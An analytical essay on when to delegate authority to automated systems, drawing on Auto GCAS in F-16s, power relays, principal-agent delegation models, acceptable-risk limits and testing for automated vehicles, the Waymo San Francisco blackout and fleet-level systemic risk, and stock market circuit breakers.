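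Some machines receive authority just when conditions are worst. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded warning to pull up played, and the instructor shouted over the radio from another jet. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

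Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs, then hands control back once the aircraft is on a safe path, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. Its designers required, in order of priority, that the system not endanger the aircraft or pilot, not interfere with normal flying, and prevent collisions.

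Earlier ground collision systems only warned the crew, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) attributes their limited success to this reliance on the pilot's response. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the automatic system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

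This case defeats a crude version of the rule, in which machines handle calm conditions and people handle emergencies. It is a weaker objection to the version that defines stability by resemblance to the tests, because a dive towards the ground, though an emergency for the pilot, is inside E for this machine. Engineers built Auto GCAS for that situation. The terrain is fixed, the manoeuvre is always much the same, and the development tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

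A critic could fairly call the rule empty if its defenders drew the boundary of E after the event, to include whichever machine had succeeded. But the Air Force finished those tests in 2010, six years before the student passed out. The boundary also excludes cases where the model no longer fits. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. For example, an aircraft with a damaged wing may not climb as the software predicts, and a new tower may be missing from the map.

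The F-16 case requires changing the formula for conditional delegation, which hands control to the fallback whenever the machine's risk exceeds the limit. If the pilot is unconscious and four seconds remain, a recovery by the machine with a one-in-ten chance of failure would exceed any normal limit, but handing control to the fallback would almost certainly kill the pilot. When no option meets the limit, authority should go to the option with the lowest risk.

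Auto GCAS also waits before acting, which avoids most of the harm from false alarms. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that the system acts only after a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up. A system that intervened earlier would disrupt low flying, and pilots would stop trusting it.

Protective relays do similar work in power grids. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, and when they indicate a short circuit, it opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. Nobody in a control room could respond in time to protect the equipment. The relay acts on its own when the grid is in trouble, but engineers understand the electrical signature of a short circuit well and can reproduce it in tests.

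Relays have also failed when the problem was of a different kind. On August 14, 2003, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star transmission line in Ohio, which was overloaded but had no short circuit. The line's high current and low voltage resembled those of a distant fault. In its 2004 final report, the US–Canadian task force identified the loss of this line as the start of the uncontrolled cascade that cut power to about 50 million people. As the first two premises would lead one to expect, a relay that was dependable in the emergency it was set to detect did harm in one that looked similar.

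Last-resort weapons on warships have the same weakness. Schraagen describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which date from the 1970s and fire automatically at incoming threats without using AI. People must switch them on, set limits for target features such as speed and angle of approach, and supervise them. Once active, the guns will also destroy a friendly target that fits those limits. The need for a fast response justifies letting them fire without the crew's approval, but the crew still has to judge beforehand whether friendly aircraft might come within range.

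### Theories that favour delegating under uncertainty

Economists have often concluded that uncertainty is a reason to delegate more, which seems to conflict with conditional delegation. Their models usually have a principal, such as a head office, and an agent, such as a local manager, who knows more about the situation but wants a slightly different outcome. In Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), the principal controls the agent by limiting which decisions are permitted, much as a regulator does with a permit. In standard versions of this model, the agent should get more freedom when their interests are closer and when the principal is less certain what to do.

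Suppose the loss equals the square of the error. The head office's uncertainty about the best decision has standard deviation σ. The manager knows the best decision but always prefers one that differs from it by b. If the head office decides alone, its expected loss is σ². If it delegates, its loss is b², so it should delegate when b² < σ².

For example, in a turbulent market, a head office's estimate of the right budget may be off by about $3 million, while the manager knows the right figure but always spends $2 million too much. If the loss is the square of the error in millions, it is 9 when the head office decides and 4 when the manager does. In a calmer market, where the head office is off by only $1 million, its loss falls to 1 while the manager's stays at 4. The head office should therefore delegate in the turbulent market and keep control in the calm one.

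In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared delegating a decision to a manager with asking the manager for a report and deciding centrally. He found that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the head office's uncertainty. A manager who wants a bigger budget will slant the report, so the head office loses some of the information.

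These results assume that the agent understands the situation, which the second premise calls into doubt for a machine. If the manager also misjudges the market, with an independent error whose standard deviation is τ, the loss from delegating becomes b² + τ². With τ at $2.5 million, the loss in the turbulent market is 10.25 from delegating and 9 from keeping the decision. Unstable conditions can raise both σ and τ, so the choice depends on which rises more. In the F-16's dive, the software was tracking the aircraft's path while the pilot was unconscious. In a strange construction zone, a remote operator with clear video may interpret the scene more accurately than the car.

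A machine near the problem can have better information than its operator, even in conditions that its designers did not test. For example, a drone may lose its radio link inside a burning building where the smoke is thicker than in any trial. The operator outside has less information than the drone and cannot steer it. The only fallback is to land on the spot, which may be worse than letting the drone look for a way out.

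Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker made a related argument about organisations in *The Management of Innovation* (1961), based on a study of some twenty Scottish and English firms. They found that a "mechanistic" organisation, with fixed roles and orders from above, suited stable conditions. Firms facing rapid changes in technology and markets did better with an "organic" form, in which authority went to whoever had the relevant knowledge and people kept redefining their tasks. New problems did not fit the existing division of work, so managers could not assign them in advance.

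The advice applies to machines only in part. Employees in an organic firm can notice that a problem is new, consult colleagues and question the goal. There is some case for giving an AI agent that can do these things more freedom in a turbulent setting, but none for giving it to a relay that applies one formula. Burns and Stalker studied how authority was shared among people who could all do these things, so their findings support decentralisation but do not settle whether machines should receive any of that authority.

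Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss without information will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, and so has only formal authority. A person who supervises a system too complex to check is in the same position. Giving subordinates formal authority makes them more willing to gather information, but the boss loses some control.

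Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans applied this reasoning to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation can give a decision to a human employee or to an AI system whose choices match the organisation's interests more closely. The employee must make an effort to learn which choice is best, and has less reason to do so if the AI will probably decide. The danger, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) puts it, is that people will "fall asleep at the wheel". When the organisation needs the employee's effort, it may do better to give the employee more authority and even to invest less in making the AI reliable.

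This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because conditional delegation gives people authority only in the rare cases when the monitor raises an alarm, about 6% of cases in the worked example. With a better machine, they would decide even fewer cases and have less reason to stay informed. The loss after a takeover, F, therefore depends partly on the rule itself. An organisation that measured F while its staff still made every decision might find a loss of 10, adopt the rule on that basis and later find that the loss exceeds the break-even of 28.6.

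## How a limit of acceptable risk is set for one system

Under conditional delegation, a machine loses its authority when its estimated risk, r(t), exceeds the limit L. Nobody can calculate L from the machine alone, because L represents how much harm people will tolerate. Engineers therefore usually start from risks that people already live with.

*Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) reviews research on the risks people accept. People accept almost any risk in activities they choose and enjoy, such as free climbing. At work, they accept a chance of death of about 1 in 100,000 per year. The accepted chance falls to about 1 in 1 million for risks they do not choose, such as dying as a passenger in a train crash, and to about 1 in 10 million for risks from chemical plants and nuclear power stations.

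### Four ways to derive a limit

One method is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which is the main criterion in Britain. It uses two boundaries. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable. Below the lower one, nobody has to reduce it further. Junietz and colleagues cite values of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year for the upper boundary, roughly the risk of dying on the road, and 1 in 10 million for the lower, roughly the chance of being struck by lightning. Between the two, the owner must adopt each safety measure unless it costs too much for what it achieves:

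adopt the measure unless cost > g × deaths avoided × value of avoiding a death

The factor g is at least 1 and weights the decision towards safety. Suppose a $300 sensor prevents 1 death per 10,000 cars over their lifetime. If avoiding a death is worth $10 million, the sensor is worth $1,000 per car, so the company must fit it. A $4,000 sensor with the same effect would be compulsory only if g were at least 4. The weakness of ALARP is that the result depends on g and on the price put on a life, and the company that pays for the sensor often does the calculation.

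A second method requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. Engineers know it by its French initials, GAMAB:

risk of the new system ≤ risk of the existing system

This avoids putting a price on life, but someone must choose which existing system to compare against, and the choice matters. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the legal scholar William Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its turnpike. A driverless car that used only the turnpike could have four times the death rate of human drivers there and still be below the rate on the most dangerous roads. Under GAMAB, whatever risk people tolerate now also counts as acceptable, even if it is needlessly high.

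The third method, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the machine with natural causes of death. The death rate is lowest at about the age of ten. If m is that rate, then:

risk to any one person from the system ≤ m / 20

The divisor of 20 accounts for people facing risks from several technical systems at once. With recent German death rates, m is about 5 in 100,000 per year, so Junietz and colleagues arrive at a limit of 2.5 in a million per year. Unlike an average over a population, the method protects each individual. But the choice of 20 is a convention, and the formula ignores any benefit from the system. The limit also tightens whenever medicine reduces childhood deaths, even if the technology has not changed.

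The fourth method, a positive risk balance, requires the machine to cause less harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated cars in 2017. If wᵢ is the share of driving done in condition i, and hᵢ is the harm per hour in that condition, the test is:

Σ wᵢ × hᵢ(machine) < Σ wᵢ × hᵢ(human)

Using the same weights for the machine and human drivers prevents a company from comparing its cars' driving in fair weather with people's driving in snow. The method does not specify whether the human is an average driver or a sober and attentive one, or how much safer the machine must be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey in which people said they would tolerate a machine four to five times as safe as a human driver, but wanted one a hundred times as safe before they would broadly accept it. They also cite a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra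 and David Groves that favours deployment when the machine is just 10% better.

### The European example

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lets the manufacturer choose the limit, but the manufacturer must take account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology, where such information is available. A footnote gives an example limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the annex containing this footnote unchanged.

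In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the Commission's own researchers Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the figure "merely one example" and suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis and an automated shuttle with buses. An average for the whole transport system does not fit any particular vehicle or route. It also includes careless drivers and older cars without the latest safety equipment, so Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could set a stricter limit to compensate.

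An hourly limit also allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the European example of one death per ten million hours would allow one death per 300 million miles. That is stricter than the overall rates Koopman and Widen give, which are one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. At 15 miles per hour, the same limit would allow one death per 150 million miles, which is worse than the British average.

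The methods can also give very different answers for the same car. Suppose someone spends 500 hours a year in a robotaxi that just meets the European example. If every death were a passenger's, that person's risk of dying would be 5 in 100,000 per year. This is half the upper boundary for ALARP but 20 times the limit based on natural mortality, which would allow 25 hours of travel a year.

The European figure is an average over all hours of operation, but L in the rule for conditional delegation applies at each moment. A car could spend 99% of its time at 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and 1% at 50 × 10⁻⁷, and its average would still be just under 10⁻⁷. A designer who wants to prevent such peaks needs a second limit on the risk at each moment.

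### Thirty million hours

Testing whether a car meets the European example takes a very long time. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, a company needs enough hours that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

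If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises from 30 million hours to about 47 million. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, come to about 14 million hours, less than half of what the test requires with no deaths. Under the EU's scheme for small production runs, a manufacturer can register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. A fleet of that size, with each vehicle driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. By then, the manufacturer would probably have changed the software many times.

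The test can also fail a car that is safer than the limit requires. A car whose true death rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. A car whose rate is a tenth of the limit would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Manufacturers therefore need other evidence. Ciuffo and colleagues describe simulations that sample many traffic scenarios and weight them by how often they occur, and simulations that replay recorded trips with new software. A third approach splits a rare failure into several more common ones that must happen together. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss the person. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the scanner misses 1 in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both fail in 1 encounter in 10 million. Testing the camera's rate takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss,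 and testing the scanner's takes about 3,000. Testing the combined rate directly would take about 30 million.

But this benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that all the misses happen in fog, which is present in 1% of encounters, and that in fog the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the scanner 1 in 10. Each sensor's overall miss rate is the same as before, but both miss the pedestrian in 1 encounter in 100,000, which is a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

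### Why the limit comes first

Engineers need the limit early because it determines how many sensors and backup systems they must build. Setting it before deployment also stops a company from adjusting it to fit the results. Without a limit set in advance, if someone died after eight million hours of operation, the company would be tempted to argue that one death per eight million hours had always been acceptable.

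The company also needs to set the length of the test in advance. Suppose it plans to pass its car if nobody dies in 30 million hours. One person dies, so the company extends the test to 47 million hours, sees no more deaths, and passes the car. Either test alone would have a 5% chance of passing a car whose risk is exactly at the limit. Allowing both attempts raises that chance to about 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it more.

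There can still be good reasons to revise a limit. Junietz and colleagues expect the acceptable risk to fall as human driving becomes safer, and Ciuffo and colleagues suggest tightening the criteria over time. A regulator might find that crash records had missed many injuries, or a company might want to use the car to carry children instead of parcels. The regulator can safely tighten the limit at once, but to loosen it, the regulator should give its reasons and then judge the car on new data, since the old data may have prompted the change.

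### One car and a hundred thousand

A rate that seems negligible for one car can still predict accidents across a fleet. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?*, a 2025 proposal from the German research organisation, makes this argument about driver-assistance systems that cause one critical event, such as a death, per billion hours. With 100,000 cars using the system for 1,000 hours each, the total is 100 million hours:

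expected events = 10⁻⁹ × 10⁸ = 0.1
chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

Each car has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death in its lifetime, which gives the manufacturer about a one-in-ten chance of at least one death across its fleet. At the European example rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of deaths in the same fleet would be ten. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it does not cover a faulty update that affects every car at once.

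Fraunhofer proposes setting the limit so low that a company would expect no critical event during the product's life. In this example, reducing the chance of such an event to 1% would require a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The method counts violations of the car's safety requirements instead of deaths, and gives less critical violations less weight. One option is to use the car industry's four grades of criticality and reduce the weight tenfold for each step down. Fraunhofer acknowledges that other weightings would typically need expert judgement, and that the method may be unusable where experts have no reasonable basis for choosing the weights.

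The proposal makes sense for a manufacturer deciding whether a defect is likely to surface, but it works less well as a public limit. If ten companies each had 10,000 of the cars, each could allow ten times the hourly rate and still have the same chance of an accident in its own fleet, so the public would face ten times as many accidents in total. A target of no accidents could also keep a useful machine off the road. If people driving for the same 100 million hours would cause ten deaths, a fully automated fleet with a 10% chance of causing one death would be a large improvement.

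### A competent driver and a safety case

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). CLEPA, the car suppliers' association, expected the rules to be implemented around late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

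The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world driving as sources of evidence, followed by monitoring after deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, company procedures and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

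A competent driver is a stricter standard than an average driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping already refers to a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, and that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses similar words. Crash statistics do not identify careful drivers, so the standard is easier to apply to particular situations. Tests in the EU regulation could be used for this. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it, in plain view, at up to 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. Passing such tests provides evidence about foreseeable situations, but the overall death rate also depends on situations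 that the test designers did not foresee.

Monitoring after approval is supposed to find those situations. In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson of Lund University objects that this turns the public into test subjects. He concludes that the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty during approval. Regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market, so testing and deployment are no longer separate. Eriksson did not study the UN rules, but his criticism applies to them to the extent that they also depend on monitoring to complete the evidence.

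Junietz and colleagues accept that the road is partly a laboratory and argue that there is no alternative. Nobody can test for dangers that nobody has imagined, and the 30 million hours show how little a company can prove beforehand. They point to aviation, where each new generation of airliners started with a higher rate of fatal accidents than its predecessors but became the safest within five to ten years. The comparison supports gradual introduction with close monitoring. It answers Eriksson's complaint about the public less well, because airline passengers choose to fly, while pedestrians cannot easily avoid streets that robotaxis use. A small initial fleet at least limits how many people face the early, less certain risk.

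### Objections to a single number

Koopman and Widen accept that a machine should cause less harm than human drivers, but deny that this is enough. One practical reason is that deaths are too rare for a company to measure its vehicles' death rate accurately in the first years, when the decision to deploy matters most.

One component can also add risk even when overall deaths fall. Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking and a self-driving system to its cars, and deaths fall by 10% compared with older cars. The braking may have prevented more deaths than that, while the self-driving system caused some new ones. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. A fairer test would compare the same car with and without the self-driving system, keeping the emergency braking in both cases.

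The remaining objections concern who dies and how. Koopman and Widen cite the case of cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which saves 900 lives overall but transfers risk to people who may not benefit from the cars. They also imagine cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car driving through a stop sign. Courts judge a driver on the particular crash, and a good record does not excuse a homicide.

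One reply, which Koopman and Widen attribute to Kalra and Groves, is that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. If the machine is already safer overall, each month its deployment is delayed to remove remaining faults leads to more deaths. This argument is strong when the improvement is well established and the faults are hard to fix, but much weaker when an easy software change would make the cars obey stop signs.

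Nolte and colleagues reply differently to a companion paper by Koopman and Widen. They argue that existing definitions of risk already allow for more than physical harm. If harm includes breaking the law or obstructing traffic, a risk calculation can include those too. But they concede that EU and UN rules do not explicitly allow this broader reading, and that it is unclear how a company would apply it.

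A broader definition would help with the stop signs but not with the pedestrians, because any single total can hide a transfer from one group to another. A separate limit for each group would prevent this:

risk to group k with the machine ≤ risk to group k without it, for every group k

This test would reject the car that saves 900 lives overall, which is a large loss of life to accept for fairness. It could also reject a car because of random variation. If a regulator compared 20 groups whose true risks had not changed, about half would appear worse off. The regulator would therefore have to name a few important groups in advance, such as pedestrians and road workers, and allow for statistical error. With those precautions, an overall limit plus a few group limits seems better than either alone.

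### Accepting risk for other people

When an authority approves a vehicle under the EU regulation, it judges the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service. The manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its life. Passengers accept some of the risk by ordering a ride, although few know how large it is. Cyclists in the next lane are also exposed to the risk, without having agreed to it.

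*Mind the gaps* (2020), by the philosopher Zoe Porter, Simon Burton and colleagues, argues that people normally bear moral responsibility for harm when they had enough control over what happened and understood it well enough. Transferring decisions to a machine weakens both conditions. If a self-driving car makes a fatal manoeuvre, the engineer did not choose it and may not have been able to foresee it. Much of the responsibility must then rest on the earlier decision to let the car drive at a given level of risk, so whoever makes that decision needs a good justification.

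*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter et al., 2023) describes what a justification should contain, using a hypothetical robotaxi service as its example. The developer must show that the benefits are real and the remaining risks tolerable, and must argue that both are fairly distributed among the people affected. On this view, a company cannot justify a risk to cyclists merely by pointing to shorter waits for its passengers.

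No one can ask every cyclist for consent, so a public authority has to decide for them. It has a better claim to do so than the manufacturer, which profits from approval, but only if the people at risk can find out what limit it accepted, challenge the decision and have the permission withdrawn. The EU's system makes this harder because an approval in one country is valid across the Union, so an authority can accept a risk for cyclists elsewhere who have no vote in its country. The regulation partly corrects this by letting each member state regulate how safely such vehicles operate on its own roads.

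## How limits are set for systemic risk

Limiting the risk from each car does not limit the risk of many cars failing at once. Suppose a regulator allows each of 1,000 robotaxis to be stuck in a traffic lane at most 1% of the time. If each car reaches that limit and they get stuck independently, about ten are stuck at any moment, and the chance of finding 30 or more stuck is below one in a million. Now suppose blackouts take up 1% of the time, and every car gets stuck during them but never otherwise. Each car still meets its limit and the average is still ten, but all 1,000 cars block the streets together 1% of the time.

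Drivers can steer round one stuck taxi, but several at the same intersection may close it. If harm grows with the square of the number of stuck cars, the average harm is about 90 times higher when the cars get stuck together than when they do so independently. A limit for the whole fleet therefore has to restrict the chance of many failures at once:

P(K ≥ k) ≤ ε

Here K is the number of cars stuck at the same moment, k is the number at which the city is in trouble, and ε is the highest chance of K reaching k that people will accept.

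Systemic risk is the risk that many linked or similar parts fail together and harm the whole. Robotaxis can fail together because they run the same software, as the nearly 3,900 cars in Waymo's June 2026 recall did. They also share their surroundings, so one storm reaches every car in a city. They rely on the same remote operators too, and an operator who can help any single car within seconds may be useless when hundreds need help at once.

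### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo had adopted these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

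In January, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars worked in the blacked-out area. Signals began to fail around noon, and for the first few hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests from the cars rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stayed at their intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

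The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to move the other cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the Saturday of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street while firefighters were on their way to a working fire. The city admits it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but it believes its busy staff left many incidents unreported.

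Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but it failed for the same reason as the cars. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

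Philip Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The company could not help so many cars at once, and Koopman thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems. An earthquake could have left thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

Waymo's timeline largely supports this criticism. The company could reasonably keep driving in the early afternoon, when its cars were coping and people needed rides. But it took almost an hour to act on the requests, even though it could count them as they came in. The power outage was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time.

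### A queue that outgrows its staff

A small calculation shows how a fleet can go from normal service to gridlock although no car disobeys its instructions. If n cars each make q requests an hour, and the staff can answer C requests an hour, they can keep up as long as:

n × q ≤ C

In an invented example, 1,000 cars that each make 0.5 requests an hour produce 500 requests an hour, well within a capacity of 1,500. In a blackout, each moving car makes 4 requests an hour, so the fleet produces 4,000 and the backlog grows by 2,500 an hour.

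That pace cannot last, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If w cars are waiting, the others make 4 × (1,000 − w) requests an hour, so the hourly change in the backlog is:

4 × (1,000 − w) − 1,500 = 2,500 − 4w

The backlog stops growing when w reaches 625. If the queue starts empty, about 395 cars are waiting after 15 minutes and about 610 after 55 minutes, which is roughly how long Waymo took to suspend its service. A car that joins the queue at that point waits about 25 minutes for an answer.

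The staff can keep up with at most 1.5 requests per car per hour. If the company doubles its fleet without hiring anyone, the limit falls to 0.75, although no car has become less safe. A car can't detect the problem because it has data only on its own requests, so someone has to monitor the queue. An alert at 100 waiting cars would go off in less than three minutes.

Stopping new trips does not free the cars already waiting. If conditions return to normal when 625 cars are in the queue, staff need about half an hour to clear the queue. In San Francisco, incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

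The example assumes that waiting cars do not affect the others, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking other robotaxis. If each stuck car causes others to ask for help, q rises with the backlog and the jam spreads faster. Answering requests in order of arrival may then be a mistake, because the car at the front of a jam has to move before those behind it. Smith was partly speculating about the cause, but his advice to manage the cars as parts of one system also follows from the arithmetic.

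### What changed afterwards

Waymo's filing describes two improvements. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Marking the region lowers q in the example, but it also means that a car sometimes crosses a dark intersection without the confirmation it once needed. Waymo accepts a little more risk from each car in return for less risk from the fleet. This is a good trade if the assistants nearly always said yes, because their checks then prevented few crashes.

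An alert about dark signals does not help with a jam that has another cause. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after the fireworks stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). Mayor Lurie then asked California for statewide standards, including proof that driverless cars can handle large incidents and a manual override that works. His letter cited reports that the overrides had not worked as designed that night (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

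In November, Waymo paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). When more storms approached five days later, the company stopped all service in the city indefinitely from 4 a.m. on November 23, before the storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Unlike the blackout, the storms were forecast, so Waymo could withdraw every car's authority before any of them got into trouble.

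Pausing the whole fleet does more harm as people come to rely on it. In July, Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from major events could be only a short-term solution, because a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital. A company that keeps enough staff for a surge can keep its service running longer, but it pays for people who have little to do on most days.

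San Francisco wants regulators to decide how much preparation is enough. SFMTA asked the state commission to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to make companies test them in exercises with the city. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules needed to address. Waymo's alert may work well, but the company alone decides how many stuck cars trigger it, and if that number is too high, some of the harm falls on the people in the ambulance.

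### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have had public limits of this kind since 1988. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%. Many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy that sold automatically as prices fell. It could protect one fund, but when many funds used it at once, their sales pushed prices down and triggered more sales. A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady recommended "circuit breakers", trading halts that give traders time to absorb news and find money to buy or to pay their debts.

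The current US rules date from 2013 and are based on falls in the S&P 500, an index of large companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A 20% fall ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

Exchanges also pause trading in individual shares whose prices move too fast, but these pauses don't protect the market as a whole. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The index never fell far enough for a market-wide halt. Although each pause followed its own rule, together they made prices less reliable. With so many shares paused, traders had trouble valuing the funds that owned them, and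 some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

A 7% fall in the index halted trading across the market on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index closed 12% down on March 16 but did not reach the 13% threshold on any of these days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. This is only moderate evidence, because the group's members run and use the system, and nobody can observe the same four days without halts.

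China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker took effect in January 2016 and followed the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day, the index hit both thresholds. On January 7, it fell 5% within about 13 minutes of the opening. After the pause, its loss reached 7% in about two minutes, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night.

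### When a limit speeds the fall

Economists call this possible acceleration the "magnet effect". Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). An investor who needs to sell today may fear that a halt will make this impossible. Let p be the chance of a halt, c the cost of being unable to sell, and s the extra cost of selling at once. The investor sells early if:

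p × c > s

If an investor would lose 3% of a holding by being unable to sell during a halt, and 0.6% by selling in a hurry, the investor sells once the chance of a halt exceeds 20%. The sale lowers the price a little, which makes a halt more likely. That gives some other investors a reason to sell too, and the market may reach a halt threshold that it would otherwise have missed.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing found a related effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell as prices approach the threshold. This makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

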